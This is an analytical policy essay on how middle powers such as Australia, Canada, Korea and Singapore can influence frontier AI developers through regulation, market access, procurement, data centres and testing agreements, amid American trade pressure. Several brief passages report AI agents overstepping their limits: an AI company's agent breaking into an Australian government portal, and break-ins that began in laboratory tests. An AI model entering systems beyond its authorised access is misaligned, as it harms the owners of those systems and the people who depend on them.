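Suppose the Australian government drops the requirement for independent evaluation from its bill in March 2027. Coercion would be the likelier explanation if American officials had named that requirement as a problem, ministers had defended it until then, and requirements that American officials had ignored stayed in the bill. Cabinet papers that weighed the likely tariff would be stronger evidence, as would a decision to restore the requirement once the threat had passed.

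If Australia dropped such duties because it preferred light rules rather than because of American pressure, ministers might have expressed doubts before any American complaint, or Australian businesses might have objected during consultation. Governments that had faced no threat might also have dropped similar duties at the same time.

Canada's reversal on its tax meets most of the tests for coercion, because Trump named the tax, the government had just defended it, and the reversal took two days. Korea's platform bill is a less clear case. The promise is in writing, but Park reported only an expected pause, and a Korean government might have delayed a contested bill anyway.

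American influence is hardest to detect when officials remove a requirement before anyone outside government sees the draft. The United States then doesn't need to make a threat, and the public record would look the same as if ministers had never wanted the requirement. The trade ministry's advice might be the only evidence.

### Are foreign rules unfair to American companies?

American critics argue that foreign governments write rules that look neutral but fall mainly on American companies. CCIA (2025) describes Korea's platform bills as "discriminatory and burdensome" and objects to restrictions on moving data abroad. ITIF's *The Korean Government Should Keep Its Word* (2025) urges Korea to abandon the bills.

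The complaint has some merit against digital services taxes, because they apply to revenue even when a company makes no profit. Canada exempted the first C$20 million, but a company with C$1 billion in taxable Canadian revenue and no profit would still have owed C$29.4 million. Supporters of the tax replied that digital companies earned large sums from Canadians while paying little tax in Canada.

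A similar argument applies to rules for frontier AI. Korea's, for instance, could so far bind only foreign companies. American developers may also have to satisfy several governments with different deadlines and tests. Chinese developers of downloadable models might escape enforcement, and most of the compliance cost would then fall on the companies against which the rules are easiest to enforce.

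The allies can answer that their thresholds depend on what a company builds, whatever its nationality. A Korean developer that reached 10²⁶ operations would have the same duties as OpenAI. Rules for large passenger jets likewise fall mostly on Boeing and Airbus because they make most of the jets. The allies can also argue that their own citizens bear the risks, as Australia found when an American company's agent broke into a government portal.

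The Mythos order also makes it harder for the US government to object to safety rules in principle. The government used an unpublished order to withdraw two models from users worldwide over a suspected safety problem. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) calls the order's breadth unprecedented and contrasts it with the administration's earlier "hands off" approach. Anthropic accepted that governments should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted them to do so through a transparent process set out in law. Korea's act at least sets out a developer's duties in advance, although the Korean government has yet to say which models they cover.

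## Can a country rely on rules written elsewhere?

A government that wants to avoid a quarrel with Washington could choose not to pass a frontier AI law. Developers already have to comply with EU and California rules, and changes that make a model safer for Germans might also protect Canadians. Canada and Singapore have no frontier law, so they already depend on foreign rules to some extent, whether or not they planned to.

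The legal scholar Anu Bradford named this kind of influence in *The Brussels Effect* (2012), which explained how the EU can set standards for foreign markets by regulating its own. Lawyers call the effect *de facto* when companies follow the European rule worldwide, usually because that is cheaper than running two versions of a product, and *de jure* when other governments copy the rule. The *de facto* effect can lead to the *de jure* one, because exporters that have paid to meet a European standard may lobby for it at home so that local rivals have to pay too.

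Many multinationals extended their compliance with the GDPR, the EU's privacy law, to other regions, and many governments passed similar laws (Mok, 2025). Mok's *Is There Still a Brussels Effect for Artificial Intelligence?* finds this effect weaker for AI, partly because countries now want models and AI companies of their own.

Greenleaf, in *EU AI Act*, distinguishes both forms from the direct reach of EU law. The AI Act covers a foreign provider if someone uses its system's output in the EU, according to *The EU AI Act* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Slaughter and May. A Singaporean company that ranks job applicants for an office in Paris will therefore have to meet the Act's recruitment rules once they apply in December 2027. It could still use a cheaper system with fewer safeguards for jobs in Singapore.

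### Does the EU meet Bradford's conditions?

Bradford's theory has five conditions. The regulator needs a large market, the capacity to enforce its rules and the political will to make them strict. It also has to regulate something that can't move away, such as consumers, and companies must find it impractical to treat that market separately.

The EU's market is large enough that Meta stayed despite GDPR fines of more than €2.5 billion and rebuilt its data systems. The company earns about a quarter of its revenue in Europe, according to *Reclaiming Constitutional Authority of Algorithmic Power* (Mei and Broyde, 2025).

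The EU's capacity to assess AI systems is more doubtful. *Europe's regulatory double bind*, in World Commerce Review, reports that EU countries have yet to designate most of the bodies that will assess these systems, and predicts that assessors will fall back on American methods. This mainly affects high-risk systems, because the AI Office supervises frontier models itself. But *The EU's Real AI Leverage* (Christoph, 2026) finds a shortage of qualified evaluators for frontier models too. A country that relies on European supervision might therefore depend in practice on American tests.

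The EU's political will has weakened, though less for frontier models than for other AI. Washington Examiner's *Europe wrote the AI rulebook Washington is arguing about* exaggerates when it calls the Digital Omnibus a regulation whose "only real purpose" was to postpone another one, since the Omnibus also added bans and left the frontier duties largely alone. However, CEPA's *Is the Brussels Effect Fading?* warns that American pressure could push Brussels into bigger changes, and a country that relied on the EU would have no vote on them.

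A country that relies on the EU's rules would also get their gaps. For example, a developer can train a small "student" model to imitate a larger "teacher", and the student may pick up much of the teacher's ability. Slaughter and May point out that the Commission's guidelines don't count the teacher's training compute toward the student's total. A capable student could therefore fall below 10²⁵ operations and escape the systemic-risk duties unless the Commission designated it.

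The fourth condition holds for models on sale. A bank can avoid European rules by moving its trading desk from Frankfurt to New York, but OpenAI's German customers would stay in Germany even if the company moved. The condition fails for a model that a company keeps in its laboratory, because the company has no European sales of that model to lose. Both break-ins that the AI Office asked about began in laboratory tests.

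Most of the disagreement is about the fifth condition, which Bradford calls non-divisibility. Suppose that following a European safety rule in the rest of the world as well would cost a developer an extra $20 million a year. The developer would save money by following the rule everywhere if a separate version for Europe cost $100 million a year, but would probably follow it only in Europe if the separate version cost $2 million.

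### Can a developer keep its safety work in Europe?

Joel Christoph, a Harvard fellow who studies AI oversight, thinks companies can cheaply follow most AI rules in one country without extending them to others, according to Schwab and colleagues' summary of his April 2026 essay. To comply with the GDPR, companies rebuilt the systems that collect and store personal data, and then had no economic reason to keep a weaker set for other countries. With AI, a company can sell the same model everywhere and change only the paperwork. European customers might get a full risk assessment while Australians get a short notice. This costs little because the company has already paid to build the model, which is the expensive part.

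Iradukunda replied to this kind of argument before Christoph's essay appeared, in an October 2025 post for the ILINA Program, an African research programme. According to Schwab and colleagues, Iradukunda argues that the safety measures in the EU's Code of Practice apply to the model itself, and that making a different model for each market would cost too much. On this view, companies that sign the Code would apply its measures worldwide.

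The two positions are closer than they look. Christoph makes an exception for frontier models, because reducing their risks may eventually require changes to the model. He adds that the EU can influence those changes only if it specifies them early enough. They disagree about how much of the Code requires changes to the model and how much requires documents about it.

Some safety work is very hard to limit to one market. Training a model to refuse requests for help with a biological weapon changes the model's weights, the numbers that training produces. To sell a version with weaker safeguards in Australia, the developer would have to train and run a second set. Security is even harder to confine to Europe, because a thief who copied the weights from a poorly protected server in Texas would have the same model. The developer also needs to run most tests of dangerous abilities only once.

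Other safeguards are not part of the model itself. A developer might use a separate program to block questions about pathogens, and an engineer could switch it off for Australian accounts. The company would gain little from this and would look reckless if someone then used the Australian service to make a weapon. Reports to regulators are the easiest part to confine to Europe, since the company only has to stop sending them elsewhere.

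Iradukunda is therefore probably right about training and security, and Christoph about paperwork. But even the paperwork could be used in other countries if regulators agreed on its format. In his February 2026 article, Christoph proposes that every evaluation summary state which version the testers examined, what access they had, how they tried to bring out dangerous behaviour and which hazards they covered. A regulator in Canberra could then decide whether the European test was good enough without repeating it. If each developer uses its own format, each regulator will design its own template, and the company may have to prepare five different packages. He thinks a shared format would matter most to countries that import AI, while countries with industrial ambitions might pay more for a domestic system to build up their own testers.

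### What have developers done?

Siegmann and Anderljung (2022) predicted that parts of the EU's regime would spread in both of the ways Bradford describes. They thought large American companies were especially likely to apply the rules for high-risk systems worldwide. No one can check that forecast properly until those rules apply, but companies have already had to respond to a rule on labelling.

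Since 2 August 2026, the AI Act has required providers to put machine-readable marks on AI-generated content. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) describes how the company marks text. Often either of two words, such as "grey" or "overcast", would fit a sentence without changing its meaning. The watermark uses a secret key and the preceding few words to select one, which leaves a pattern that readers can't see but someone with the key can detect.

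Anthropic applies the watermark worldwide because it doesn't "yet have a durable way to scope it by region", so an essay Claude drafts for a student in Toronto carries a watermark that no Canadian law requires. This is close to a textbook case of non-divisibility. Slaughter and May say that running different models in different regions also often takes too much computing power.

Canadians can't count on keeping this benefit. Anthropic says it will continue to evaluate other approaches, and the watermark angered some users, so the company may have a commercial reason to limit it to Europe if it finds a way. Other developers have responded differently. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was mainly marking images and audio. And while a watermark helps people identify a model's text, it doesn't stop the model from helping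 with a cyberattack.

Companies find it easier to withhold a product from a region than to change how a model writes there. When OpenAI launched its advanced voice mode in September 2024, it left out the EU, the UK, Switzerland and Norway. The same year, Meta withheld Llama models that handle images from release in Europe. FII Institute, a Saudi non-profit, reports that worries about regulation led the biggest provider of open-source models to withhold releases from the EU in 2024 and 2025. It also cites a survey in which nearly 60 percent of EU and UK developers reported launch delays and a third said they had removed features to comply. These figures are weak evidence of the AI Act's effects, because the Act doesn't apply in the UK and placed no duties on model providers until August 2025. Privacy law probably caused some of the delays.

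When a company doesn't release a model in Europe, though, people elsewhere lose the protection of European rules. Meta, for example, could offer Australians a model that it had never prepared for the AI Office to examine.

Published safety frameworks are available to readers in every country, but EU rules are only part of the reason. Anthropic and OpenAI published their first frameworks in 2023, before either the AI Act or California's SB 53 became law. California has since required companies to publish them, so an official in Ottawa can read them on the companies' websites. The EU's Code gives outsiders less, because signatories send their full frameworks and model reports to the AI Office and must publish summaries only where that is necessary to deal with systemic risks.

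Iradukunda's argument also applies only to companies that have signed the Code, and Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba have not. All three have released models that anyone can download, so some of the models easiest to obtain in Singapore or Sydney come from non-signatories.

Smaller developers of open models rarely mention EU law. Mojica-Hanke (2026), in *Studying AI Act Mentions*, searched Hugging Face, the largest platform for sharing models, and found few explicit references to the AI Act. Developers who did mention it wrote more about who was responsible, often the user, than about how they had complied. A developer can follow a law without citing it, and the act imposes few requirements on many small models. Still, the study offers little sign that the act has changed developers' habits on the platform.

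### What stays in Brussels and Sacramento?

Safer training and public documents reach other countries because developers have little reason to withhold them. Other protections depend on the developer's relationship with a particular authority.

A country that relies on foreign rules may not be told promptly about incidents that affect it. OpenAI told the Australian government about the Medicare breach in September 2026, although its agent had entered the portal in June, and no EU or Californian rule required it to tell the government sooner. Developers send European incident reports to the AI Office and Californian ones to the state's Office of Emergency Services. From 2027 the Californian office will produce an annual summary that combines and anonymises the incidents, so an Australian official couldn't use it to warn a hospital whose computers an agent had entered.

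The AI Act offers a partial remedy by allowing the Commission to share confidential information with foreign regulators that have signed an agreement to protect it. A country that wanted to rely on the EU could start by negotiating such an agreement.

The Commission can demand access to a model for its own evaluation, but the developer doesn't have to give a Canadian tester access. Canada would also struggle to get the Commission to act on its behalf. According to the EU AI Act Newsletter, national authorities in the EU can request enforcement, companies that build on a model can complain, and the scientific panel can alert the AI Office to a risk. A foreign government could write to the Commission, but it would have no formal role.

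Anthropic's watermark travels with the text, but the company decides who can use the detector. In *How Claude marks AI-generated content*, it offers early access to regulators, journalists, fact-checkers and researchers, among others, but the only civil society groups it mentions are those in the EU, so a consumer group in Seoul might have to wait for access.

Citizens of a country without its own AI law also have little recourse when an AI system harms them. The Brussels Times' *Is the EU AI Act reviving the Brussels Effect?* (2026) argues that the act should be judged by whether people can challenge harmful outcomes. If criminals used a model to shut down a hospital in Ontario, an EU fine on the developer would not compensate the patients, who would need a remedy in Canadian law.

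Mei and Broyde raise a broader objection to the Brussels effect. They accuse Bradford of treating companies' compliance as moral approval of European values, when companies comply mostly because they fear fines and exclusion from the EU market. People outside the EU also have not consented to its rules. If the Commission decided that a developer had reduced a risk far enough, Canadian voters who disagreed could not remove the officials responsible.

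### How Switzerland relies on the EU

Switzerland chose not to copy the AI Act. In February 2025 its government decided to ratify the AI convention of the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, and to make targeted changes to existing laws. It planned to have a draft ready for consultation by the end of 2026. The convention deals mainly with public authorities and lets each country decide how to handle private companies, so it does not require Switzerland to impose duties on frontier developers.

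According to CEPA, Swiss officials want their rules to be compatible with the EU's so that domestic firms don't suffer, but they are wary of adding EU-style requirements. A Zurich company that sells software in Munich has to follow the AI Act there but can follow lighter rules at home. In effect, Swiss users depend on whatever the EU persuades OpenAI or Google to do, although the government has not presented its approach as a plan for frontier safety.

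Swiss users have also shared some of the drawbacks of European regulation. They had to wait for OpenAI's voice mode along with people in the EU, which suggests that the company treated the whole region as one market. This probably makes relying on EU rules safer for Switzerland than for Australia, because Swiss customers are likely to get the model prepared for Europe.

Relying on foreign rules still leaves Switzerland exposed to EU decisions. In 2021 Swiss talks with the EU on a wider treaty collapsed, and the EU stopped recognising Swiss assessments of medical devices under its new rules, so Swiss manufacturers had to appoint representatives inside the EU. The EU could withhold similar cooperation on AI during a later dispute.

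Unlike Switzerland, Norway is incorporating the AI Act into its own law, CEPA reports. Norway belongs to the European Economic Area, whose non-EU members apply much of the EU's market law without a vote on it. It will therefore have domestic authorities that can enforce the act, while Switzerland will not. Australia and Canada are outside the area, so they would have to copy the text without joining the system that enforces it.

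### Have other governments copied the AI Act?

Few countries have copied much of the EU's AI Act. CEPA found similar frameworks only in Canada and Brazil, which were still drafting theirs, and in Peru, which had two AI laws resembling the EU's but little capacity to enforce them. Canada's bill lapsed in January 2025. Brazil's Senate approved its bill in late 2024, but only after industry had persuaded legislators to weaken some of the rules for high-risk systems.

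Few governments have copied the EU's act as a whole, but it is too strong to say that few have followed the EU, because partial copying is more common. Slaughter and May call the record "mixed" and point to the risk tiers and transparency duties in Korea's act and the Brazilian bill. Schwab and colleagues report that Kenya and Nigeria are drafting some of the most demanding duties for providers among the twenty jurisdictions they surveyed. But it is uncertain how much Korea took from the EU, especially on frontier models, and Kenya's draft isn't binding yet.

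Scholars offer several explanations. Ugo Pagallo of the University of Turin, cited by CEPA, blames the complexity of the EU's AI Act, which combines product safety, fundamental rights and voluntary codes. *Brussels effect or experimentalism?* finds that the act's influence abroad better fits experimentalism, a theory in which governments try out their own rules and learn from one another's results. Chatham House's *The EU's new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025) similarly predicted that the EU's rules would offer lessons to other countries, even as many of them moved away from hard regulation. Japanese officials took a similar approach in 2026, comparing the EU's thresholds and fines with American ones before outlining a narrower bill.

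Under the GDPR, if the European Commission decides that a country protects personal data adequately, companies can send data there from the EU without extra safeguards. Japan obtained such a decision in 2019 and Korea in 2021. A government that copied the AI Act would get no similar benefit, and its companies would still have to prove their compliance in Europe.

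## What leverage do middle powers have over frontier developers?

A government that wants more protection than foreign rules give it, such as a prompt warning when an AI agent breaks into its computers, has to get it from the developer. It can bargain with access to its market, government contracts, the powers of existing regulators, sites for data centres, parts for AI chips, or skilled testers. Middle powers have used these to get information, promises and changes to consumer products. None of the five countries is known to have made a developer change how it trains a frontier model.

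### Conditions on market access

A parliament can set conditions that companies must meet before they serve local customers. Australia has done this to social media companies, with mixed results.

In February 2021, Australia was about to make Facebook and Google pay publishers for news. Facebook blocked news in the country for about a week and restored it after the government softened the bill. Both companies signed deals with publishers, but in 2024 Facebook's owner, Meta, said it would not renew its deals. Canada passed a similar law in 2023. Google agreed to pay C$100 million a year, while Meta blocked news in Canada and was still blocking it more than two years later.

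Australia got more from its ban on social media accounts for under-16s, which took effect on 10 December 2025. Platforms can be fined up to A$49.5 million if they don't take reasonable steps to keep younger children off. No major platform left, and the companies removed about 4.7 million accounts in the first weeks. Canada's Bill C-34 would copy the ban and add duties for chatbots. Stan (2026), in *Canada's social media ban also takes aim at AI chatbots*, notes that the bill goes further than Australia's law and that enforcement will be the hard part.

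Large American companies will accept an unwelcome rule, such as Australia's age ban on social media, to keep a rich market of 28 million people. But duties for frontier developers would be harder to enforce. An Australian official can check the age ban by trying to open an account as a 14-year-old, but can't check from Canberra whether a developer is keeping a test in Texas secure.

Using this lever is also risky for the government. If the developer left, hospitals and software companies that had built products on its model would have to replace it, and the US government might retaliate.

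### When would a developer stay?

A simple model shows why a developer might leave one country but accept the same rule from several. It is only an illustration, and all its figures are invented. The developer stays if:

**annual profit from the market > cost of compliance + expected cost of copying**

The expected cost of copying is the chance that other governments adopt the rule, multiplied by what that would cost the developer.

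Suppose a developer earns $50 million a year in one country. The country then demands an independent evaluation of each new model, which costs the developer $40 million a year. The developer sees a 25 percent chance that governments elsewhere will copy the rule, which would cost it $160 million, so the expected cost of that risk is another $40 million. The total of $80 million is more than the developer earns in the country, so it leaves. Without the risk of setting a precedent, it would have stayed and made a $10 million profit.

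Suppose five such countries jointly refuse access to a developer that doesn't comply. A rule backed by five governments is more likely to spread, so the chance of copying rises to 50 percent. If each country insists on its own evaluation, the developer pays for five. If they share one rule, the developer pays $40 million for a single evaluation and $5 million for paperwork in each of the other four countries.

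| | One country | Five countries, five rules | Five countries, one rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profit at stake | $50m | $250m | $250m |
| Cost of compliance | $40m | $200m | $60m |
| Expected cost of copying | $40m | $80m | $80m |
| Total cost | $80m | $280m | $140m |
| Developer's choice | Leave | Leave | Stay |

These countries need a single shared rule as well as a combined market, because five separate evaluations would use up most of the extra profit at stake. With one rule, they could impose compliance costs of up to $170 million before the developer left, compared with only $10 million for a single country.

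The model leaves out several things that matter in practice:

- A developer has more options than staying or leaving. It could sell an older model in the five countries and keep the newest one back, much as Meta kept Facebook running in Canada without news.
- Current profit may be a poor measure of what a market is worth. A developer that is losing money may stay because it expects the market to grow.
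- Some developers might want other governments to copy the rule. If a company already pays for outside evaluation, a wider duty would put the same cost on its rivals.
- A developer that gives its model away for download may have no local profit to lose.
- The model assumes that the governments will carry out their threat. A developer that thinks Australian hospitals can't do without its model may stay in the market and ignore the rule.

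### Could the five countries bargain as a bloc?

Australia, Canada, Japan, Korea and Singapore together have about 250 million people, more than half the EU's population. The Lowy Institute argues that an AI company might dismiss one country's concerns but would struggle to dismiss those of a whole bloc. It interprets a November 2026 statement by Japan and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations, which includes Singapore, as collective rulemaking. But the statement is about keeping a choice of technology suppliers, and a government can want several suppliers without imposing safety duties on any of them.

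Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) lists four strategies for middle powers: share sovereignty with other countries, specialise in part of the supply chain, align with one of the AI superpowers, or hedge by using AI from several countries.

The five haven't formed a bargaining bloc, and one would be difficult to hold together. A developer could offer Korea a large data centre in return for an exemption, and Korea would gain the investment while the other four lost bargaining power. The members would have to agree in advance to refuse such offers, but they already compete for data centres.

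### Government purchasing

Ministries control their own contracts, so they can set conditions without a new law, though they may then have to pay more or choose from fewer bidders. Japan's procurement guideline works this way, but no developer is known to have changed a model because of it.

Buyers have had more success influencing where companies store data. In May 2025 OpenAI began letting organisations store data in Japan, Korea, Singapore and India. This helps a ministry that must keep citizens' records in the country, but it doesn't affect whether the model can help someone write malicious software.

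Brookings recommends that middle powers pool their purchasing through binding and reciprocal commitments, starting with hospitals, power grids, railways and other systems where buyers care about security and legal control as well as price. A Japanese company that made AI for power grids could then count on customers in Korea and Europe. Brookings mainly wants to help middle powers build their own suppliers, but the same buyers could also refuse any American model that lacked an independent evaluation, though they might get a less capable system as a result.

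### Existing regulators

Privacy regulators have probably forced more visible changes than any AI law in the five countries. In February 2025 Korea's privacy commission got the Chinese developer DeepSeek to suspend new downloads of its app. DeepSeek revised its privacy policy, stopped sending users' prompts to a company affiliated with TikTok's owner, and returned to Korean app stores in April. After Italy's privacy regulator acted against ChatGPT in 2023, OpenAI withdrew the service from Italy for about four weeks and restored it with clearer privacy notices and an age check.

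Both regulators used laws that were already in force, so they could act within weeks. They also threatened the companies' access to new users, which the companies valued. But a privacy commission can only enforce privacy law. Korea's commission could ask where DeepSeek sent a conversation, but it had no obvious basis for asking whether the model could help make a weapon. People could also still download the model itself.

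### Sites and energy for data centres

National and local governments control the land, permits and grid connections that data centres need. Only 12 percent of the world's AI capacity is outside the United States and China, according to a Federal Reserve estimate cited by the Lowy Institute, so most developers can build elsewhere. A host government also has to deal with electricity demand and local opposition.

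Australia has gone furthest in setting terms, but its data centre standards and the parliamentary committee's idea of early access for security agencies are still proposals. Trump's threat to tax American companies that build abroad could also make them less willing to accept conditions.

Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to very advanced AI, suggests that middle powers offer developers sites for secure data centres, and work with them on construction, in exchange for guaranteed continued access to the best models. Forethought thinks developers would benefit too, because data centres abroad would strengthen their position against their own government. Leicht told Reed (2026) in an interview that he also favours exchanging computing capacity for access.

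A host government gains bargaining power once a developer has built there. Before construction, the developer can take its money to another country, but it can't move the building afterwards, so the government could then demand more. Economists call this shift the *obsolescing bargain*. Developers know about it and are likely to ask for guarantees before they build.

A local data centre also can't ensure access if the US government orders an American company to cut off foreigners. The June 2026 order on Mythos and Fable depended on who was using the models, wherever the servers were, so servers in Sydney wouldn't have kept Fable running for Australians.

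### Chips and other inputs

American AI companies depend on parts and machines from middle powers. Brookings lists wafers, memory chips and production equipment from Europe, Japan and Korea. Korean companies make most of the world's high-bandwidth memory, which supplies data to AI processors fast enough to keep them busy. Private companies own these products, but their governments can restrict exports.

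No government is known to have won a safety concession by withholding exports. Doing so would hurt the country's own exporters first, and might drive customers away for good. In 2019 Japan tightened controls on three chemicals that Korean chipmakers needed. Korean companies kept producing, found other suppliers and bought more at home, and Japan lifted the controls in 2023.

Brookings says middle powers shouldn't use their inputs to apply pressure, because this would provoke the confrontation they want to avoid. It argues that mutual dependence should give both sides a reason for restraint. A Korean minister could therefore use memory chips to discourage Washington from cutting off Korea's access to models, without threatening to stop shipments. The chips would be less useful for getting OpenAI to accept an evaluation, since Korea would have to risk one of its largest industries to enforce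 a technical rule.

### Testing expertise and voluntary agreements

Governments can also offer developers help they want. The UK's AI Security Institute has the strongest record of doing so. In 2025 it sent OpenAI more than a dozen reports of weaknesses in an OpenAI agent's safeguards against biological misuse, and OpenAI fixed some of those weaknesses. This is a rare case of a government outside the United States changing a frontier product for users everywhere. The institute needed skilled staff and secure facilities to do this work, and OpenAI could have refused to take part.

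Several governments have signed agreements that combine testing with other things developers want. Britain's memorandum with OpenAI covers data centres, the use of AI in public services and the sharing of security information. Anthropic signed a memorandum with Japan's AI Safety Institute in October 2025 and another with the Australian government in 2026. Under the Australian memorandum, Anthropic would share findings about risks and take part in joint evaluations. Korea's June 2026 agreement with Anthropic provides for tests in Korean.

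These agreements are quick to make because they need no legislation, but they are also easy to abandon. A government that hopes for investment from a developer may not want to complain publicly when the developer breaks a promise. The agreements also give a country little protection against Washington, as Britain found in June.

### What did Ottawa get from OpenAI after Tumbler Ridge?

On 10 February 2026 an 18-year-old, Jesse Van Rootselaar, killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, six of them at a secondary school, and then killed herself. OpenAI had closed her ChatGPT account in June 2025 for breaking its rules on violence. OpenAI's vice-president Ann O'Leary (2026) wrote to Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, that staff had considered telling the police but saw no "credible and imminent planning".

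Solomon summoned OpenAI staff to Ottawa on 24 February. He was disappointed that they brought no substantial new safety measures, according to Bloomberg Government's *Canada Wants OpenAI to Give Safety Proposals After Mass Shooting* (2026). Ministers warned that if OpenAI didn't make changes, the government would require them through two planned bills on privacy and online harms, The Logic reported.

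O'Leary sent the letter on 26 February. On 4 March Solomon held a video call with OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and announced changes that he said Altman had agreed to. Some of those changes are better documented than others.

| Change | What is known |
|---|---|
| More flexible criteria for telling the police | OpenAI said it had already made this change, and would now report the account it closed in 2025 |
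| Direct contact with Canadian police | OpenAI promised this at the ministers' request |
| Better detection of banned users who return | OpenAI promised this after discovering that Van Rootselaar had used a second account |
| Referring distressed users to local services | OpenAI promised to expand this |
| Review of cases flagged in the past | Solomon said Altman agreed; OpenAI did not specifically confirm it |
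| Examination by the Canadian AI Safety Institute | Solomon said in April that the institute had access to all of OpenAI's "protocols" |

The direct police contact is Ottawa's clearest gain, because OpenAI said the ministers had asked for it. The new reporting criteria matter more, but OpenAI says it began refining them "several months" before the letter, so Ottawa may have had nothing to do with them. Global News asked the company exactly when it had made the changes and got no answer.

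BetaKit's *OpenAI sets new safety standards following Solomon meeting* reports that Altman's promises closely matched those in the letter. The main additions were the review of old cases and a report on how OpenAI finds high-risk users. Global News' *OpenAI agrees to strengthen safeguards following B.C. mass shooting* (2026) quotes Solomon as saying that the review would find cases OpenAI had missed and report them to the police. No results appear to be public. The safety institute was working on its own report in April, according to Narcity's *AI safety institute looking at OpenAI protocols* (2026), but there is no sign that it has published the report.

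The promises didn't stop the government from introducing both bills, C-34 and C-36, in June.

Commentators also disagree about whether more reports to the police would be an improvement. Geist (2026), in *More Transparency Not Police Reporting*, would rather make companies disclose more about how they handle such cases. He told BetaKit that a lower threshold for mandatory reporting could harm privacy, and that people wouldn't want Google to monitor their emails and report them. The technology commentator Amber Mac replied that the comparison fails because companies design chatbots to be agreeable and persuasive.

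Canadian authorities had much less success in getting OpenAI's records. British Columbia's attorney general, Niki Sharma, said the company refused to give the provincial government the Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history (Weichel, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*, 2026). The province's privacy commissioner ordered OpenAI to produce documents for an investigation, and the company asked a provincial court to review the order (The Brandon Sun, *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting*, 2026).

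In September the province sued OpenAI in California, where victims and their families have also brought cases. OpenAI asked the court to dismiss the lawsuits and keep the shooter's ChatGPT conversations sealed, arguing that conversations with AI deserve the same free-speech protection as books and video games (McIntyre, *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits*, 2026). In early December a judge ordered the release of the conversations (CP24, *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations*, 2026). Most of the redactions must be removed (The News International, *OpenAI ordered to disclose Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT records in California lawsuits*, 2026).

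The province therefore made more progress in an American court than it had by asking OpenAI directly. Any middle power could try this, since a California court can enforce its orders against companies based there. But the province depends on American law and judges, and can sue only after the harm has happened.

### Leicht's case against regulating development from abroad

Leicht, in *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, argues that AI safety advocates should stop using middle powers to influence how American companies develop models. His criticism covers most conditions on market access. If a developer can't afford to leave a market or build a separate model for it, a rule about what it may sell there also changes how it develops its models.

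His leading example is the EU's AI Act. He thinks its code for frontier models is well designed, but expects serious enforcement to fail once a duty becomes burdensome, because developers will ask the US administration for help. He also doubts that the EU gained much beyond what California's SB 53 already requires.

Leicht thinks this kind of regulation worked better when few politicians were paying attention. Officials could agree on technical rules, and companies could build compliance departments before opponents organised. The EU's privacy law benefited from this lack of attention. But AI is now a major political issue, and American officials watch for foreign rules that affect US companies.

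He also believes such efforts do harm. American opponents can call any safety proposal "European-style", and open talk of constraining the United States from abroad makes treaties harder to negotiate. Within a middle power, safety advocates lose influence if they ask the government to use its limited leverage to benefit the whole world.

Leicht wants middle powers to work on how their own countries use AI and cope with its effects. A government that can't stop a model from helping hackers can still pay hospitals to fix their software, prepare for job losses, and build up industries that the American AI economy needs. He told Reed that only a frontier model of their own would guarantee them access. He put the cost at about $500 billion over four years and thought they probably wouldn't build one.

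Leicht's argument is strongest against burdensome duties, such as a long wait for an independent evaluation, and weaker against incident reporting, which OpenAI has said it would accept in Australia. Reporting also serves his goal of resilience, because a hospital can't repair a weakness if nobody tells it that an AI agent got into its systems.

The evidence for a backlash is mixed. California, New York and Illinois all passed frontier AI laws after the EU did, so the association with Europe hasn't stopped American states from legislating. It may still have made a federal law harder to pass.

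### How do other writers answer him?

*How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Winter-Levy et al., 2026), by three researchers at the Carnegie Endowment, argues that the right strategy depends on how AI develops, mainly on how fast the frontier advances and on the size of the "frontier premium", the gap between the best models and cheaper alternatives. Together these two variables produce four scenarios, called Chokepoint World, Transform or Die, Tiered Access and Adopt for Advantage.

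In Chokepoint World, where progress is fast and the gap is large, the United States has the means and a motive to restrict its best models. A middle power's best protection may then be to supply something the AI industry can't easily replace. Winter-Levy considers such chokepoints valuable in almost every future.

The scenarios also affect how well a country could bargain over safety. If cheap models were nearly as good as the best ones, Australia could refuse OpenAI's terms without losing much, but Australians might then switch to downloadable models whose developers are even harder to regulate. If the gap were large, Australia would lose more if a developer left, so its government would find it harder to insist on a costly rule.

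Forethought agrees with Leicht that middle powers should secure access to the best models, but unlike him, it recommends that they not build their own. It also wants them to use their leverage to influence AI development, which he advises against. It expects the US government to need allies in its competition with China, and suggests that middle powers ask for transparency about the instructions developers give AI systems used in the US government, and eventually demand that any superintelligence refuse to help one country dominate the others.

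Allies would need an alternative to make these demands credible, and Forethought suggests being willing to sell chips and chipmaking equipment to China instead of the United States. It admits that this is far outside normal politics. Japan and Korea rely on American troops, so American officials might not believe the threat. Forethought also sees a problem with its final demand, a superintelligence that no American government could redirect, because the United States would have to give up an extraordinary amount of control.

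Brookings partly disagrees with Leicht about regulation, saying that access to the European market has changed how large American technology companies behave. But it calls regulation without independent capability "dependence management". It recommends that middle powers build a few important parts of the AI industry together and keep American suppliers for the rest.

Middle powers might also gain influence by checking and certifying AI. *Brokerage in the Black Box* (Tran, 2026) makes this argument about Korea, Singapore and India, which it calls "technological swing states". Even developers can't fully explain how their models reach an answer, so governments increasingly rely on audits, certificates and required disclosures. The United States and China also struggle to verify each other's claims about AI. A country that both trust could gain influence by running tests or translating between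 different sets of rules.

Tran describes three strategies for such countries. They can delay commitments and keep ties with both sides, align with one power on some issues but not others, or help rival governments agree on standards. Singapore has partly followed the third strategy by mapping AI Verify to an American framework and hosting American and Chinese researchers.

Acting as a broker between Washington and Beijing doesn't require a large market, so the role could suit Singapore particularly well. However, both governments have to want a broker, and developers have to give its testers access to their models. Korea's AI Safety Institute, for example, can't compel a developer to submit a model. Beijing and Washington would have little reason to trust a certificate based only on a company's documents.

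### Which disagreements are factual?

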